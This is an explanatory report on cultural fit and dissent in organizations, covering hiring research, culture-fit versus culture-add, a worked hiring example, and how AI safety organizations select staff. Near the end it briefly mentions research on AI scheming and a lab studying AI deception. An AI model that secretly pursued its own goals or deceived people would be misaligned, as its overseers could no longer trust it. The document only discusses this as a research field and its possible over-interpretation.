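Silence is easier to reverse than a change of mind. Collecting written opinions before a discussion, anonymously where possible, might be enough to bring out the view of a newcomer who disagrees but keeps quiet. Once she has come to agree with the group, someone else has to raise the objection.

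Managers could scan e-mail for employees who are drifting away, but Corritore and colleagues strongly advise against using such measures to select, reward or punish individuals. Predictions about one person are much less reliable than averages across many, and the scanning could create distrust. Dissenters would probably also learn to disguise their language more carefully.

More open disagreement is not always better. Corritore and colleagues describe a study that used Slack messages from 117 remote software teams to measure how differently members discussed the same topics. Teams that expressed more diverse ideas were less likely to meet their milestones while they were defining the problem, more likely to meet them in the middle of the project, when they were probably generating ideas, and less likely again near the end. Meeting milestones is an incomplete measure of success, because a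 team can quickly agree on the wrong problem and still finish on time. The study may therefore have missed some benefits of diverse views at the first stage, where one might expect them to help most.

In a study of anonymous Glassdoor reviews of nearly 500 public companies, companies whose employees disagreed about their company's culture had a lower return on assets. Companies whose employees each mentioned a wider range of cultural themes had higher market valuations and produced more and better patents. These are correlations, and the number of themes in a review is a crude measure of how many ideas its writer has. Still, the results raise the possibility that a newcomer can learn her colleagues' way of working without giving up her own.

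### Where it pays to stand out

In *Fitting in or Standing Out*, Goldberg, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) used the same company's e-mails to study whether a poor fit is ever an advantage. They expected this to depend on a person's position in the e-mail network. Some employees, known as brokers, link groups that otherwise have little contact. Others belong to a close-knit group in which most of their contacts also write to one another.

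On average, an increase of one standard deviation in cultural fit roughly halved the risk of dismissal. The benefit was much greater for brokers. A broker whose fit was two standard deviations below the mean was about ten times as likely to lose her job as one whose fit was two standard deviations above it. In close-knit groups, however, employees with a very high fit were more than three times as likely to lose their jobs as those with a very low fit.

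The researchers suggest that brokers have access to unusual information but lack close colleagues who will vouch for them, so they need to seem familiar to everyone. Members of a tight group already have their colleagues' trust, but they all hear much the same things, so a member who is different stands out as having something to add. The researchers could not test this explanation, because their only measure of the quality of people's work was managers' opinions of it.

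Managers' ratings showed a similar pattern. In close-knit groups, employees with a very low fit had nearly a 50 percent chance of a favourable rating, while those with a very high fit had almost none. But brokers with a very low fit had about an 80 percent chance. Joining a close-knit group may therefore protect a misfit from dismissal without earning her better ratings than a broker with a similarly low fit. The ratings results are less certain because they rest on 166 observations, and the reversal was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded messages sent through distribution lists.

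Corritore and colleagues advise managers to put misfits in roles where they can form strong ties within one group. This is a reason not to start someone hired to think differently as a roving adviser or a liaison between departments, even though such jobs seem to offer the widest audience. She may be safer spending her first year with one team that comes to trust her. But her ideas may not spread beyond that team, and its members will have plenty of time to persuade her to think as they do.

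The studies of this company all cover a single employer that may not be typical, since it has a strong culture and a habit of doing business by e-mail. They too measure how much people stand out by how differently they write. Colleagues may like an engineer who never swears, but be far less tolerant of one who keeps saying that their main project will fail.

### An experiment with onboarding

Employers have some influence over what newcomers learn in their first days. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them in or Eliciting Their Best*, tested this in a field experiment at a large outsourcing company in India. They compared the company's usual onboarding with two alternatives. One encouraged newcomers to express their personal identities and emphasized their "authentic best selves", and the other emphasized pride in belonging to the company.

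After six months, the newcomers whose introduction had focused on their own identities were more likely to have stayed than those in the other two groups, and their customers were more satisfied. An employer may therefore improve retention by asking newcomers what they do best before telling them what the company stands for. This change would be inexpensive and would come in the same early months when slow adaptation predicted dismissal at the American company.

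Neither outcome measures diversity of thought. A newcomer could stay for six months and please her customers while adopting every opinion her colleagues hold. The exercise also drew on personal strengths, which are easier for an employer to welcome than objections to its strategy. An organization that wanted to preserve dissent would need to run a similar experiment and compare newcomers' private opinions and their willingness to voice them when they start and a year later.

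Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other studies, which she denies. Harvard's findings did not concern the onboarding experiment, but they make it unwise to rely on its result without independent confirmation.

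## Hiring for culture fit and for culture add

At the three Korean companies that Oh and colleagues studied, who was hired did more to make colleagues alike than who applied or who left. What interviewers look for therefore matters to an employer that wants to keep people who think differently. According to Kellogg Insight's *Stop Hiring for “Cultural Fit”* (2020), the vast majority of managers surveyed worldwide count cultural fit among their top priorities in hiring.

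Many employers would struggle to say what candidates are supposed to fit. The software company Buffer's post *Why We’ve Stopped Saying “Culture Fit” and What We’re Saying Instead* (2017) cites a survey in which 59 percent of respondents had rejected a candidate for lacking cultural fit, but only 54 percent said their organization had a clearly defined culture. At least one respondent in twenty had therefore rejected someone for not fitting a culture that the respondent did not describe as clearly defined.

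### What interviewers mean by fit

Between 2006 and 2008, the sociologist Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired graduates for elite American law firms, investment banks and management consultancies, 40 from each type of firm (*Hiring as Cultural Matching*, 2012). She also spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at one firm. She could not sit in on job interviews, but she talked to the interviewers afterwards and attended the meetings where they chose whom to hire.

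The interviewers were mostly working lawyers, bankers and consultants with little training in interviewing. Their firms told them to assess fit along with skills. Rivera asked 40 people from each type of firm to rank their criteria. Fit came first for 30 of those from law firms, 26 from banks and 16 from consultancies.

The interviewers Rivera studied seldom used "culture fit" to mean agreement with the firm's values. They wanted colleagues whose company they would enjoy, she wrote in The New York Times' *Guess Who Doesn't Fit In at Work*. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", in which interviewers consider whether they would mind being stuck at an airport with the candidate.

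Interviewers treated hobbies and background as evidence of fit. Rivera showed some of them made-up résumés for candidates, including "Blake", who rowed and played lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a law firm that prided itself on being rough and tumble laughed at these sports and rejected him, although his grades were good enough and he had relevant experience. A manager at an upper-class investment bank chose him because the manager thought lacrosse would help him get along with people on the trading floor.

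Interviewers also judged ability by resemblance to themselves. One consulting director said that colleagues who were very fast at arithmetic wanted to hire people like themselves, while those who reached answers by intuition preferred intuitive candidates. She thought the firm needed both. This matters more for cognitive diversity than the squash does, because an interviewer can exclude a whole way of thinking while believing that she is judging only ability. At the firm where Rivera worked, a manager argued against a man who had done well on a business problem, saying that his taste for eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film made him "too intellectual". The firm did not invite him back.

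Demographic diversity did not prevent any of this. The firms tried to attract women and ethnic minorities, and the firm Rivera observed hired them at higher rates than white and male applicants. But one law firm's hiring manager was proud that a new recruit had told her, "we all have the same personalities".

A candidate usually needed an interviewer to argue for them when the group met to decide. One banker, who felt he wasn't typical of his firm, had done this only once. He argued successfully for a shy applicant whom colleagues looking for a "frat boy" might have passed over. An organization that loses employees who don't fit in may therefore also lose the people most willing to hire others like them.

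The difference between industries suggests that giving interviewers something else to judge can reduce their reliance on fit. Consultancies cared least about fit, although new consultants do more teamwork and meet more clients than new lawyers, so the demands of the job don't seem to explain the difference. Consultancy interviews, however, included a business problem lasting 20 to 30 minutes. Even so, two-fifths of the consultancy interviewers ranked fit first, and one recalled letting through a candidate with a mediocre solution because he would "quickly become everyone's best friend".

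Rivera studied prestigious employers whose applicants had already passed a demanding screen, and she relied mostly on what interviewers said about themselves. She did not examine whether the people they chose did better work.

### The case for hiring people who fit

The interviewers wanted fit partly because most new hires left within four years, and the firms hoped that people who fitted in would stay longer.

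Research on existing employees gives that hope some support. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) combined the results of 172 studies, 110 of them on person–organization fit. The table shows their average correlations, corrected for measurement error. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that scores are normally distributed. A figure of 50 in that column would mean that fit made no difference.

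| Outcome | Correlation with fit | Of 100 people with above-average fit, number above average on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the organization | 0.51 | 67 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.44 | 65 |
| Intention to quit | −0.35 | 39 |
| Helping colleagues and other voluntary effort | 0.27 | 59 |
| Performance of assigned tasks | 0.13 | 54 |
| Overall job performance | 0.07 | 52 |

The correlation between fit and actually leaving was −0.14, which may not be negligible. If a fifth of the staff leave, a correlation of that size means that about 24 percent of people with below-average fit go, compared with 16 percent of the others.

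Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006), in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, found a stronger link between fit and leaving, 0.24. On the same assumption, about 28 percent of people with below-average fit would leave, compared with 12 percent of the rest. This is slightly more than the twofold difference in the worked example of dissenters, but the estimate rests on only eight samples. Hoffman and Woehr (2006), in *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, likewise found that fit had weak to moderate links with performance, voluntary effort and turnover.

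Arthur and colleagues asked whether employers should use fit to choose staff, and were doubtful. Fit correlated 0.15 with job performance, and the link varied so much between studies that an employer could not count on finding any in its own workplace. All of the performance studies measured fit among people who already had the job, rather than among applicants. These people had already passed whatever screening the employer used, which may have made the link look weaker than it is.

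In the United States, if a hiring test disproportionately screens out a protected group, the employer has to show that the test relates to the job. Federal guidelines accept performance and length of service as evidence but, as Arthur and colleagues note, do not list job satisfaction. An employer therefore could not defend such a test by showing that the people who pass it are more satisfied with their jobs.

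The kind of fit matters too. In the 2005 analysis, job satisfaction correlated 0.51 with a match in values, 0.31 with a match in goals and only 0.08 with a match in personality. Arthur and colleagues found that a match in values was also the best predictor of staying, with a correlation of 0.38, though this figure comes from only five samples totalling 942 people. An employer worried about turnover therefore has some reason to ask about values, but much less reason to look for people whose personalities match the staff's.

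### Why fit predicts feelings better than work

Part of the gap comes from how researchers collect the data. In many studies, the same employee rates both her fit and her satisfaction. An employee having a bad month may rate both low, and one who likes her job may be reluctant to say that she does not belong there. Fit correlated 0.56 with satisfaction when employees judged their own fit, but 0.29 when researchers calculated it by comparing employees' descriptions of themselves with other people's descriptions of the organization.

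The problem is clearer in studies of voluntary effort, where the correlation with fit was 0.45 when one person supplied all the ratings and 0.06 when different people did. The second figure comes from only three samples, but the gap suggests that some of the apparent benefit of fit comes from using a single rater.

Some of the gap is probably real. An employee can become unhappy without losing anything, but she loses her salary if she resigns and may lose her job if she works badly. Kristof-Brown and colleagues suggest that these barriers keep many unhappy people working normally. Performance also depends on skill, which sharing an employer's values does not improve. Arthur and colleagues found that the link between fit and performance shrank from 0.15 to 0.06 once they allowed for satisfaction, commitment and intention to quit. Most of the small benefit seems to come from people working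 somewhat better when they like their workplace.

A more serious problem for employers is that interviewers are poor judges of fit. Across six samples, impressions of a candidate's fit correlated 0.50 with job offers. When researchers instead calculated fit from separate descriptions of the candidate and the organization, the correlation was only 0.03, also across six samples, most of them the same. Kristof-Brown and colleagues concluded that impressions formed during hiring have "little, if any, connection with reality". An employer can therefore accept that people who share its values tend to stay, but doubt that its interviewers can identify them.

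### Where culture add came from

The idea behind culture add is older than the phrase. In 1987, the year of Schneider's best-known article, the psychologists Muchinsky and Monahan distinguished fitting in by resembling one's colleagues from fitting in by supplying what they lack, which they called complementary fit. Researchers then concentrated on resemblance and on whether jobs give people what they want. By 2005 Kristof-Brown and colleagues had found only one study of how well people's abilities met the needs of the organization as a whole.

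The design firm IDEO did much to popularize hiring for culture add among employers, although it had not always objected to hiring for fit. IDEO's *How I Hire* (2013) said that the firm's interviewers had good reason to talk about "good cultural fit". But in *Hiring*, Diego Rodriguez of IDEO argued that hiring for fit leads over time to "uniformity and irrelevancy". He preferred to hire for cultural contribution, by imagining how the candidate's point of view could change the way the company worked. Managers would have to ask what their culture lacked and where they wanted it to go.

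By 2017 other companies used similar phrases. Buffer mentions "cultural add" at the music-streaming company Pandora and "culture complement" at the software company Adobe. Ragan's *Lisa Lee*, a conference biography of Pandora's diversity director, lists a talk called "Culture add is the new culture fit".

These employers did not all mean the same thing. In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Hire for Culture Fit or Add?* (2017), the management scholar Adam Grant described adding skills. IDEO had many designers, but its projects required them to understand unfamiliar places quickly, so it hired anthropologists. It then needed people to explain what the anthropologists had learned, so it hired screenwriters and journalists. Grant advised looking for a new gap whenever one background starts to seem uniquely valuable.

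Others use "culture add" mainly to promote inclusion. Tulshyan's *Don't Hire for Culture Fit* (2022) calls hiring for fit one of the most exclusionary practices in use and recommends culture add as the inclusive alternative. But recruiting more women and ethnic minorities does not by itself bring in different ways of thinking, as the firms Rivera studied show.

Buffer combines culture add with "values fit", a term it took from the software company Atlassian. Candidates must share Buffer's values but don't have to share its employees' opinions or backgrounds. Interviewers ask every candidate the same questions in the same order and know beforehand what counts as a good, middling or poor answer. They also consider whether the candidate might challenge the company's thinking or bring a viewpoint it lacks.

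### What the evidence for culture add amounts to

A direct test would fill some vacancies by culture fit and similar ones by culture add, then compare the results over several years. It would measure whether the people hired stayed, how well they worked, whether they still disagreed with their colleagues, and whether decisions improved. IDEO and Buffer report nothing like this. Buffer says that teams at Atlassian became more diverse after it adopted values fit, but gives no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. It is unclear whether any employer has run such a test.

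Grant supports his argument with research on about 200 start-ups in Silicon Valley. None of the companies whose founders put culture fit first had failed, and they were more likely than others to go public, but their market value then grew the slowest. Grant concludes that fit is good early on and dangerous later, when a company has to adapt to outside changes.

That reading is plausible, but the other founders in the research put skills or potential first, not culture add. The slow growth might also arise because fit helps weak companies survive, so more of them reach the stock market and bring down the average for companies that hired for fit.

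Structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale, much as Buffer does, have much better support. Arthur and colleagues cite a 2001 analysis in which highly structured interviews predicted job performance with correlations of 0.40 when they assessed interpersonal skills and 0.31 when they assessed communication, both at least twice the figure for fit.

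This evidence shows that interviewers judge some skills fairly well when they use a consistent method, but it doesn't support the case for culture add because it doesn't measure whether an unusual viewpoint is worth having. An employer could just as easily use a structured interview to hire for culture fit, for example by asking every applicant about rowing and scoring their enthusiasm.

### Whether culture add is as vague as culture fit

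Every candidate differs from the staff in some way, so an interviewer can reject anyone for lack of culture fit or accept anyone for culture add. An interviewer who likes Blake can say that his polish would add something to her scruffy law firm. One definition listed by SHRM, an American association for human-resources managers, makes this easy by describing culture add as the sum of many different types of diversity. Replacing "culture fit" with "culture add" on the score sheet would then change hiring very little.

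An employer hiring for culture add can decide what is missing before it meets any candidates. If nobody on its staff has ever investigated an industrial accident, for example, it can look for someone who has. That criterion excludes almost everyone, and two interviewers who read the same résumé should agree on who meets it, whereas a call for "fresh perspectives" excludes nobody. IDEO's decision to hire anthropologists was similarly specific.

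An employer can also make culture fit more specific by writing down which values it requires and what answers would demonstrate them. Both "culture fit" and "culture add" are vague when the employer leaves the criterion to each interviewer's taste.

When current staff list the perspectives their organization lacks, they can include only the gaps they know about. Staff who all trust the same method may not count its critics as a missing perspective, since they think those critics are wrong. To find more gaps, staff could consult outsiders or former employees, or review past mistakes and consider who might have caught each one.

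Employers may also mistake a different background for a different viewpoint. An anthropologist who has read the same books as the team's designers and admires the same products may add less than a designer who dislikes those products. It would be safer to ask candidates to criticize some of the team's work and see whether they notice anything new.

### Two candidates for a forecasting job

Suppose a team that forecasts risks from AI is hiring and has two finalists, Lena and Ruth, who both badly want to prevent an AI catastrophe. The team's four forecasters think there is a 70 percent chance that AI systems will carry out AI research without human help by the end of 2030. Lena puts the chance at 75 percent. Ruth, who spent ten years forecasting electricity demand, puts it at 20 percent because she expects shortages of power and computer chips to slow research down.

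Lena scores 8 out of 10 on a forecasting exercise, and Ruth scores 7. The team could choose between them in three ways.

In an unstructured fit judgement, the interviewers chat with each candidate and give a second mark out of 10. They enjoy talking to Lena, who finishes their sentences. The conversation with Ruth keeps returning to power stations.

With a values-only screen, interviewers ask both candidates the same questions about purpose and conduct, such as when they last reported a result their manager did not want. The interviewers grade the answers only as pass or fail, without asking for a forecast, and both candidates pass.

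With a written list, the team agrees before advertising on what it lacks and how many points each item is worth. It offers up to 4 points for a well-argued case that progress will be slower than the team expects, up to 3 for a record of forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and up to 3 for knowledge of physical limits such as power supply. Lena gets 0, 1 and 1. Ruth gets 3 for each. (All the scores are invented.)

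| Method | Lena | Ruth | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise plus unstructured fit judgement | 8 + 9 = 17 | 7 + 5 = 12 | Lena |
| Exercise, after both pass the values-only screen | 8 | 7 | Lena |
| Exercise plus written list | 8 + 2 = 10 | 7 + 9 = 16 | Ruth |

Under the fit judgement, Ruth would have lost even with a perfect 10 on the exercise, because her 5 for fit would have brought her total to only 15. Under the values-only screen, Lena still wins, but by one point, and Ruth would have won with a 9 on the exercise. The screen removes the penalty for disagreeing with the team but doesn't reward disagreement, so if most good applicants share the team's forecast, most of its hires will too.

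The written list changes the result, and would even if the team gave it only a fifth of the weight. Ruth would also win 13 to 10 without the 4 points for arguing that progress will be slow. The team might do well to drop that item, because applicants can fake an opinion more easily than a ten-year record, and someone hired for an opinion may feel she has to keep it. If Ruth's job depends on her experience instead, she can change her mind when the evidence changes and still be useful.

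The team has to write the list before its members hear Ruth's forecast, because after that she will look like a mistake. Suppose they average her 20 percent with their own four estimates of 70 percent, which gives 60 percent. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 70 percent, as the team believes, including Ruth worsens its expected score from 0.21 to 0.22. If the true chance is 50 percent, including her improves the score from 0.29 to 0.26.

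By the team's own estimate, then, it does slightly better without Ruth. Her forecast helps only if the true chance is below 65 percent, and the team can't expect that benefit unless it admits it may be wrong. Van den Steen's manager, who pays extra for people who agree with her, is in the same position. But this calculation covers only Ruth's forecast. Her knowledge of power supply might change her colleagues' estimates, and the team could value that knowledge without accepting her conclusion.

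### After the candidate accepts

Hiring for culture add affects who joins, but not how colleagues treat them. If the rates in the worked example applied to Ruth, she would have about a 37 percent chance of still being on the team and still disputing its forecast after three years, whichever hiring method the team had used.

Ruth may be more likely to leave than Lena, since studies link poor fit to turnover. But the strongest link was with fit on values, and Ruth passed the values screen. The studies did not measure whether disagreement about facts has the same effect as disagreement about values. Lena may be happier at first simply because she agrees with her colleagues more often.

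Ruth's manager also isn't bound by the score sheet, and decides which questions she works on and whether anyone reads her answers. A team that hires her for her knowledge of electricity and then has her format its reports still has the gap it hired her to fill. It may even be worse off, because power supply is now ticked off the list and nobody is looking for another person who understands it. The team could guard against this by going through the list every year and checking what its members have actually contributed.

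## Whom AI safety organizations attract and select

Lena and Ruth both wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, and both applied for the forecasting job. Many people with the same aim never apply to a given organization, because they think its strategy is wrong or know nobody who works there. Those who do apply usually have to show that they share its mission. Much of the public information about how organizations check this is about Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic describes its culture as "safety-first", but it sells AI and is far larger than most safety nonprofits, so its methods may not be typical.

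### Who applies

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of their first hires came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and time can help others most. This pattern closely resembles the first stage of Schneider's theory, in which the founders' goals determine who finds an organization appealing.

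Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its public share sale in November 2026 created hundreds of millionaires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, Axios' *Scoop* reported in August 2026. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, hoping that a rival will tire of hearing the same reason (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). This may also strengthen recruits' commitment to their reasons, since they have to explain them to someone who wanted them to choose differently.

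A company known for taking AI risk seriously can still put off people who share its concern. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Presumably few of them apply, so Anthropic's applicants have already sorted themselves on the disputed question of whether a careful company makes the world safer by building advanced AI itself. If those who object work at nonprofits or universities instead, the field keeps their views, but Anthropic does not hear them from its own staff.

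Other people stay away because the field seems strange to them. Until recently, most academics saw research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI act according to human values, as a fringe interest. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people were suspicious of alignment research in the way they are of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

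That reluctance is fading. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A larger pool of applicants probably contains more kinds of people, but it also makes it easier for selectors to insist on a familiar outlook. A mentor with five able applicants for a place may have to accept a weaker researcher to get that outlook, while a mentor with a hundred can find a strong researcher who shares it.

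### Anthropic's culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with a specially nominated employee. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that would cost revenue. A former employee said that interviewers work from suggestions, not a full script, which may explain the difference. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

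Co-founder Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews "since day one", but the stock question seems to be newer. Two former employees told Axios that it was not originally part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, indicate that interviewers were asking it by 2025. Anthropic may have added the question because its success gave people a new reason to apply. Few people would have joined an AI safety start-up in 2021 mainly to get rich, so interviewers had less need to ask about that motive.

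The investment firm SignalFire's article *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) quotes Nick Lewis, who runs recruitment for Anthropic's sales and other commercial jobs. He said Anthropic was comfortable turning away "even top-tier talent" who did not connect deeply with its mission and values. The culture interview is meant to find out whether a candidate would thrive in a "high-cooperation, mission-first environment", and he praised interviewers for their commitment to finding "the right cultural fit".

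Those criteria can conflict. A candidate who would give up a fortune to prevent a catastrophe meets the standard for mission, but if she also disputes most decisions, an interviewer may doubt that she is cooperative enough. Lewis said that the company's leaders make space for disagreement, citing company-wide question sessions, anonymous feedback and detailed reviews of failed experiments. Such practices might well help a dissenter after she joins, but we can't tell from them how often interviewers approve dissenters. Lewis also had reason to be positive, as a recruiter giving an interview about his employer's success.

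One former employee's memoir suggests that Anthropic did not always treat disagreement as a failing. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls a conversation with a co-founder in 2022, when he was considering an offer. Vendrov argued that the government would not act on AI until far too late, so the company's strategy had to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder told him he was wrong, because serious people in Washington were watching closely, and Vendrov decided to join at that moment. He wrote the account from memory years later, and Anthropic was much smaller in 2022, but the co-founder did keep recruiting him after he challenged the company's strategy.

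The interviewers may be fairly new. Lewis said employees could start interviewing after 30 days at the company and several stages of training. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If so, many people judging candidates' fit could have passed the same interview within the past year. They have had little time to absorb their colleagues' opinions, which may make them more open to unusual candidates. But the training presumably teaches them all to look for the same things.

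### Commitment, agreement and familiarity

Some organizations test how familiar candidates are with the AI safety community, as well as their commitment to the purpose and agreement with the staff's beliefs. People who hire for AI safety jobs have described judging applicants' values by the events they have attended, the programmes they have completed and how fluently they use the field's vocabulary. An experienced civil servant who has worried about AI for years could fail all three tests.

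Even a question aimed at commitment can penalize a candidate for her beliefs.

| What the interviewer asks | What it mainly tests | Why a committed dissenter might do badly |
|---|---|---|
| How would you feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its stock went to zero? | Commitment | She thinks rivals would carry on, so stopping would make nobody safer |
| What moral quandary have you faced, and what did you do? | Conduct | She resolved it in a way the interviewer disapproves of |
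| How would you use AI on a problem in your field? | Skill and enthusiasm | She thinks current AI is too unreliable for that problem |
| Which of the field's courses and events have you attended? | Familiarity | She learned about the subject somewhere else |

The third question comes from Lewis's account that Anthropic wants people who are excited to work alongside AI, "not just tolerant of it". This makes sense for a company whose staff use Claude all day, but it also favours people who are already impressed by AI, and they probably expect faster progress than others do.

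The stock question raises a similar problem, because how much a person would sacrifice to prevent a disaster reasonably depends on how likely she thinks it is. Two candidates may care equally about human life, but the one who puts the risk at 2 percent has less reason to welcome the loss of her savings than the one who puts it at 50 percent. If interviewers passed candidates who doubt the risk half as often as others, the earlier worked example suggests that the dissenting share of the staff would settle at 6.7 percent instead of 12.

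Candidates can also learn the expected answer. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews before applying to the top AI companies. Suppose that 60 of every 100 candidates are truly committed and all of them give the answer interviewers want. If 12 of the other 40 give it too, 83 percent of those who pass are committed. If coaching raises that number to 32, the figure falls to 65 percent, barely better than choosing at random. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

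Once an interview question is well known, it catches only the candidates who answer candidly. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is a single anonymous post, and the writer may have misread the interviewer. But an organization that relies on staff to report unwelcome test results would be making a mistake if it rejected candidates for honest answers it disliked.

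Anthropic's recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. A binding pledge is harder to fake than an opinion, and it doesn't require a candidate to hold a particular forecast. It is also easier for someone with savings and no children, so it may make the staff less diverse in other ways.

Judging ability may also be getting more subjective. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise, as AI agents take on more of the work. An interviewer can check whether a candidate knows how to write efficient code, but she is more likely to credit him with good judgment if he reaches the same conclusions she would, much as the consultants in Rivera's study preferred people who solved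 problems the way the consultants did.

### Referrals and routes in

Smaller organizations often rely on people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that a stranger who applies is "literally a random person from the internet" whom he has to investigate. Much of that work is already done when he knows the applicant.

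Referrals are also important in operations, management and other jobs outside research. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a panel discussion on such careers, describes entry as largely informal and dependent mostly on referrals and "ecosystem fluency". This leaves people from outside the community without a clear route in. Some former government employees have heard that they would be too rigid for AI safety, although work in fields such as public health often requires quick decisions with poor information.

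Some staff come from outside the AI safety community. One example is Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at Apollo Research, a London organization that studies deception by AI models. She had worked for a consultancy's technology arm, an online retailer and Singapore's public service. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, has set up a three-month residency to bring people into generalist jobs. A residency lets an organization see how an unfamiliar person works before deciding whether to hire them, so it does not have to rely on the person's connections.

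People who bring experience from elsewhere don't necessarily disagree with the organization that hires them. An operations manager from Singapore, for example, may bring better ways of running the organization but fully accept its view of AI. She may also have less influence over its research than an insider who disputes the main hypothesis.

### The dispute over value alignment

Effective altruists often say they want to hire "value-aligned" people. They have used the term to mean supporting the movement, sharing a general worldview or prioritizing the same problems. A candidate who shares the aim but rejects the worldview therefore counts as aligned under one meaning but not another.

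Critics within the movement have argued since at least 2020 that strong value alignment makes it worse at correcting its mistakes. They accept that like-minded people work together quickly because they don't have to keep debating first principles. But they argue that when everyone in a group shares the same assumptions, nobody thinks the alternatives are worth investigating. Minor criticism may even make the group more confident, because members take it as proof that they welcome dissent. They may think that anyone who makes a more basic criticism hasn't understood.

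The critics also describe a cycle much like Schneider's. Leaders move between the same institutions, choose recruits and grant recipients who think as they do, and so influence who will lead next. People who feel out of place leave or never join. Some members said privately that they had reservations but did not raise them publicly for fear of losing respect or funding.

The movement's own surveys give the critics some support. In 2019, 81 percent of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. The figure among academic philosophers was about 23 percent. Effective altruism's emphasis on results would attract consequentialists whether or not their view is the better one. But people who agree on ethics may still disagree about how AI systems will behave, and much of the critics' other evidence is personal experience.

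Defenders of value alignment reply that much of the work is hard to supervise. A manager may not know for years whether a line of research was useful, so she has to trust that the researcher is pursuing it because it matters and not because it will be easy to publish. Besley and Ghatak's model supports this reply, since in it workers who care about the result need less reward for their effort.

Another reply is that indifference to AI risk matters more in employees who may be promoted. An organization can hire an accountant who has no interest in AI risk if she expects only ever to do accounting. But if it hires an indifferent programme manager, it must later either deny her promotion or let her help set its strategy. A poor hire might also use what she has learned to speed up dangerous AI development at another company, or get a job she is unsuited to at a second safety organization because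 the first one's name is on her résumé.

The last reply deserves more weight for some jobs than for others. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 percent of hires from outside the community turn out badly, compared with 5 percent from inside it, and that insisting on an insider leaves the post empty for three more months. Hiring the insider reduces the chance of a bad hire by 5 percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile only if a bad hire would destroy more than 60 months' worth of work, since 5 percent of 60 is 3. An events manager is unlikely to do that much damage, but someone who can copy a dangerous model, or who decides what a whole team works on, could.

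The replies about effort and trust are reasons to require commitment, but the critics mainly object to requiring agreement. The two are harder to separate in the reply about strategy, because a future leader has to understand why the organization acts as it does. But she can understand a strategy without believing in it. Interviewers could test that understanding by asking a candidate to make the best case for the organization's approach and then to criticize it.

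### A small and well-connected field

An organization whose staff are too alike can compensate by listening to outsiders, but many of the outsiders an AI safety organization hears from have similar backgrounds and the same funders. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism funds much of the field's training, including MATS.

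Staff move between organizations in the field. The founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR has also hired people who previously worked for the grantmakers Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy and for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. In the San Francisco Bay Area, many researchers also have close friends or partners at the organizations they work with or evaluate.

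None of this proves that the people involved think alike, since academics also share funders, marry each other and train one another's students. What researchers in the field choose to study is better evidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the components inside a model do, "misguided". He attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability sometimes reinvent existing methods because they don't follow publications in language processing, the older field.

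Transformer quotes other researchers who see a similar danger in work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare it to ape-language research 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could talk read too much into the animals' behaviour. They note that most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who expect very powerful AI soon. Concerned researchers could therefore over-interpret ambiguous behaviour, and colleagues who share their concerns may not correct them. This does not establish that any particular result is wrong.

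Members of the field defend its closeness by pointing to the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and says that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A warning about a new model is of little use if it appears after the model's successor. Researchers therefore post their work online and discuss it with people they know, often on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field. Peer review is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because some overworked reviewers use chatbots to do their reviews.

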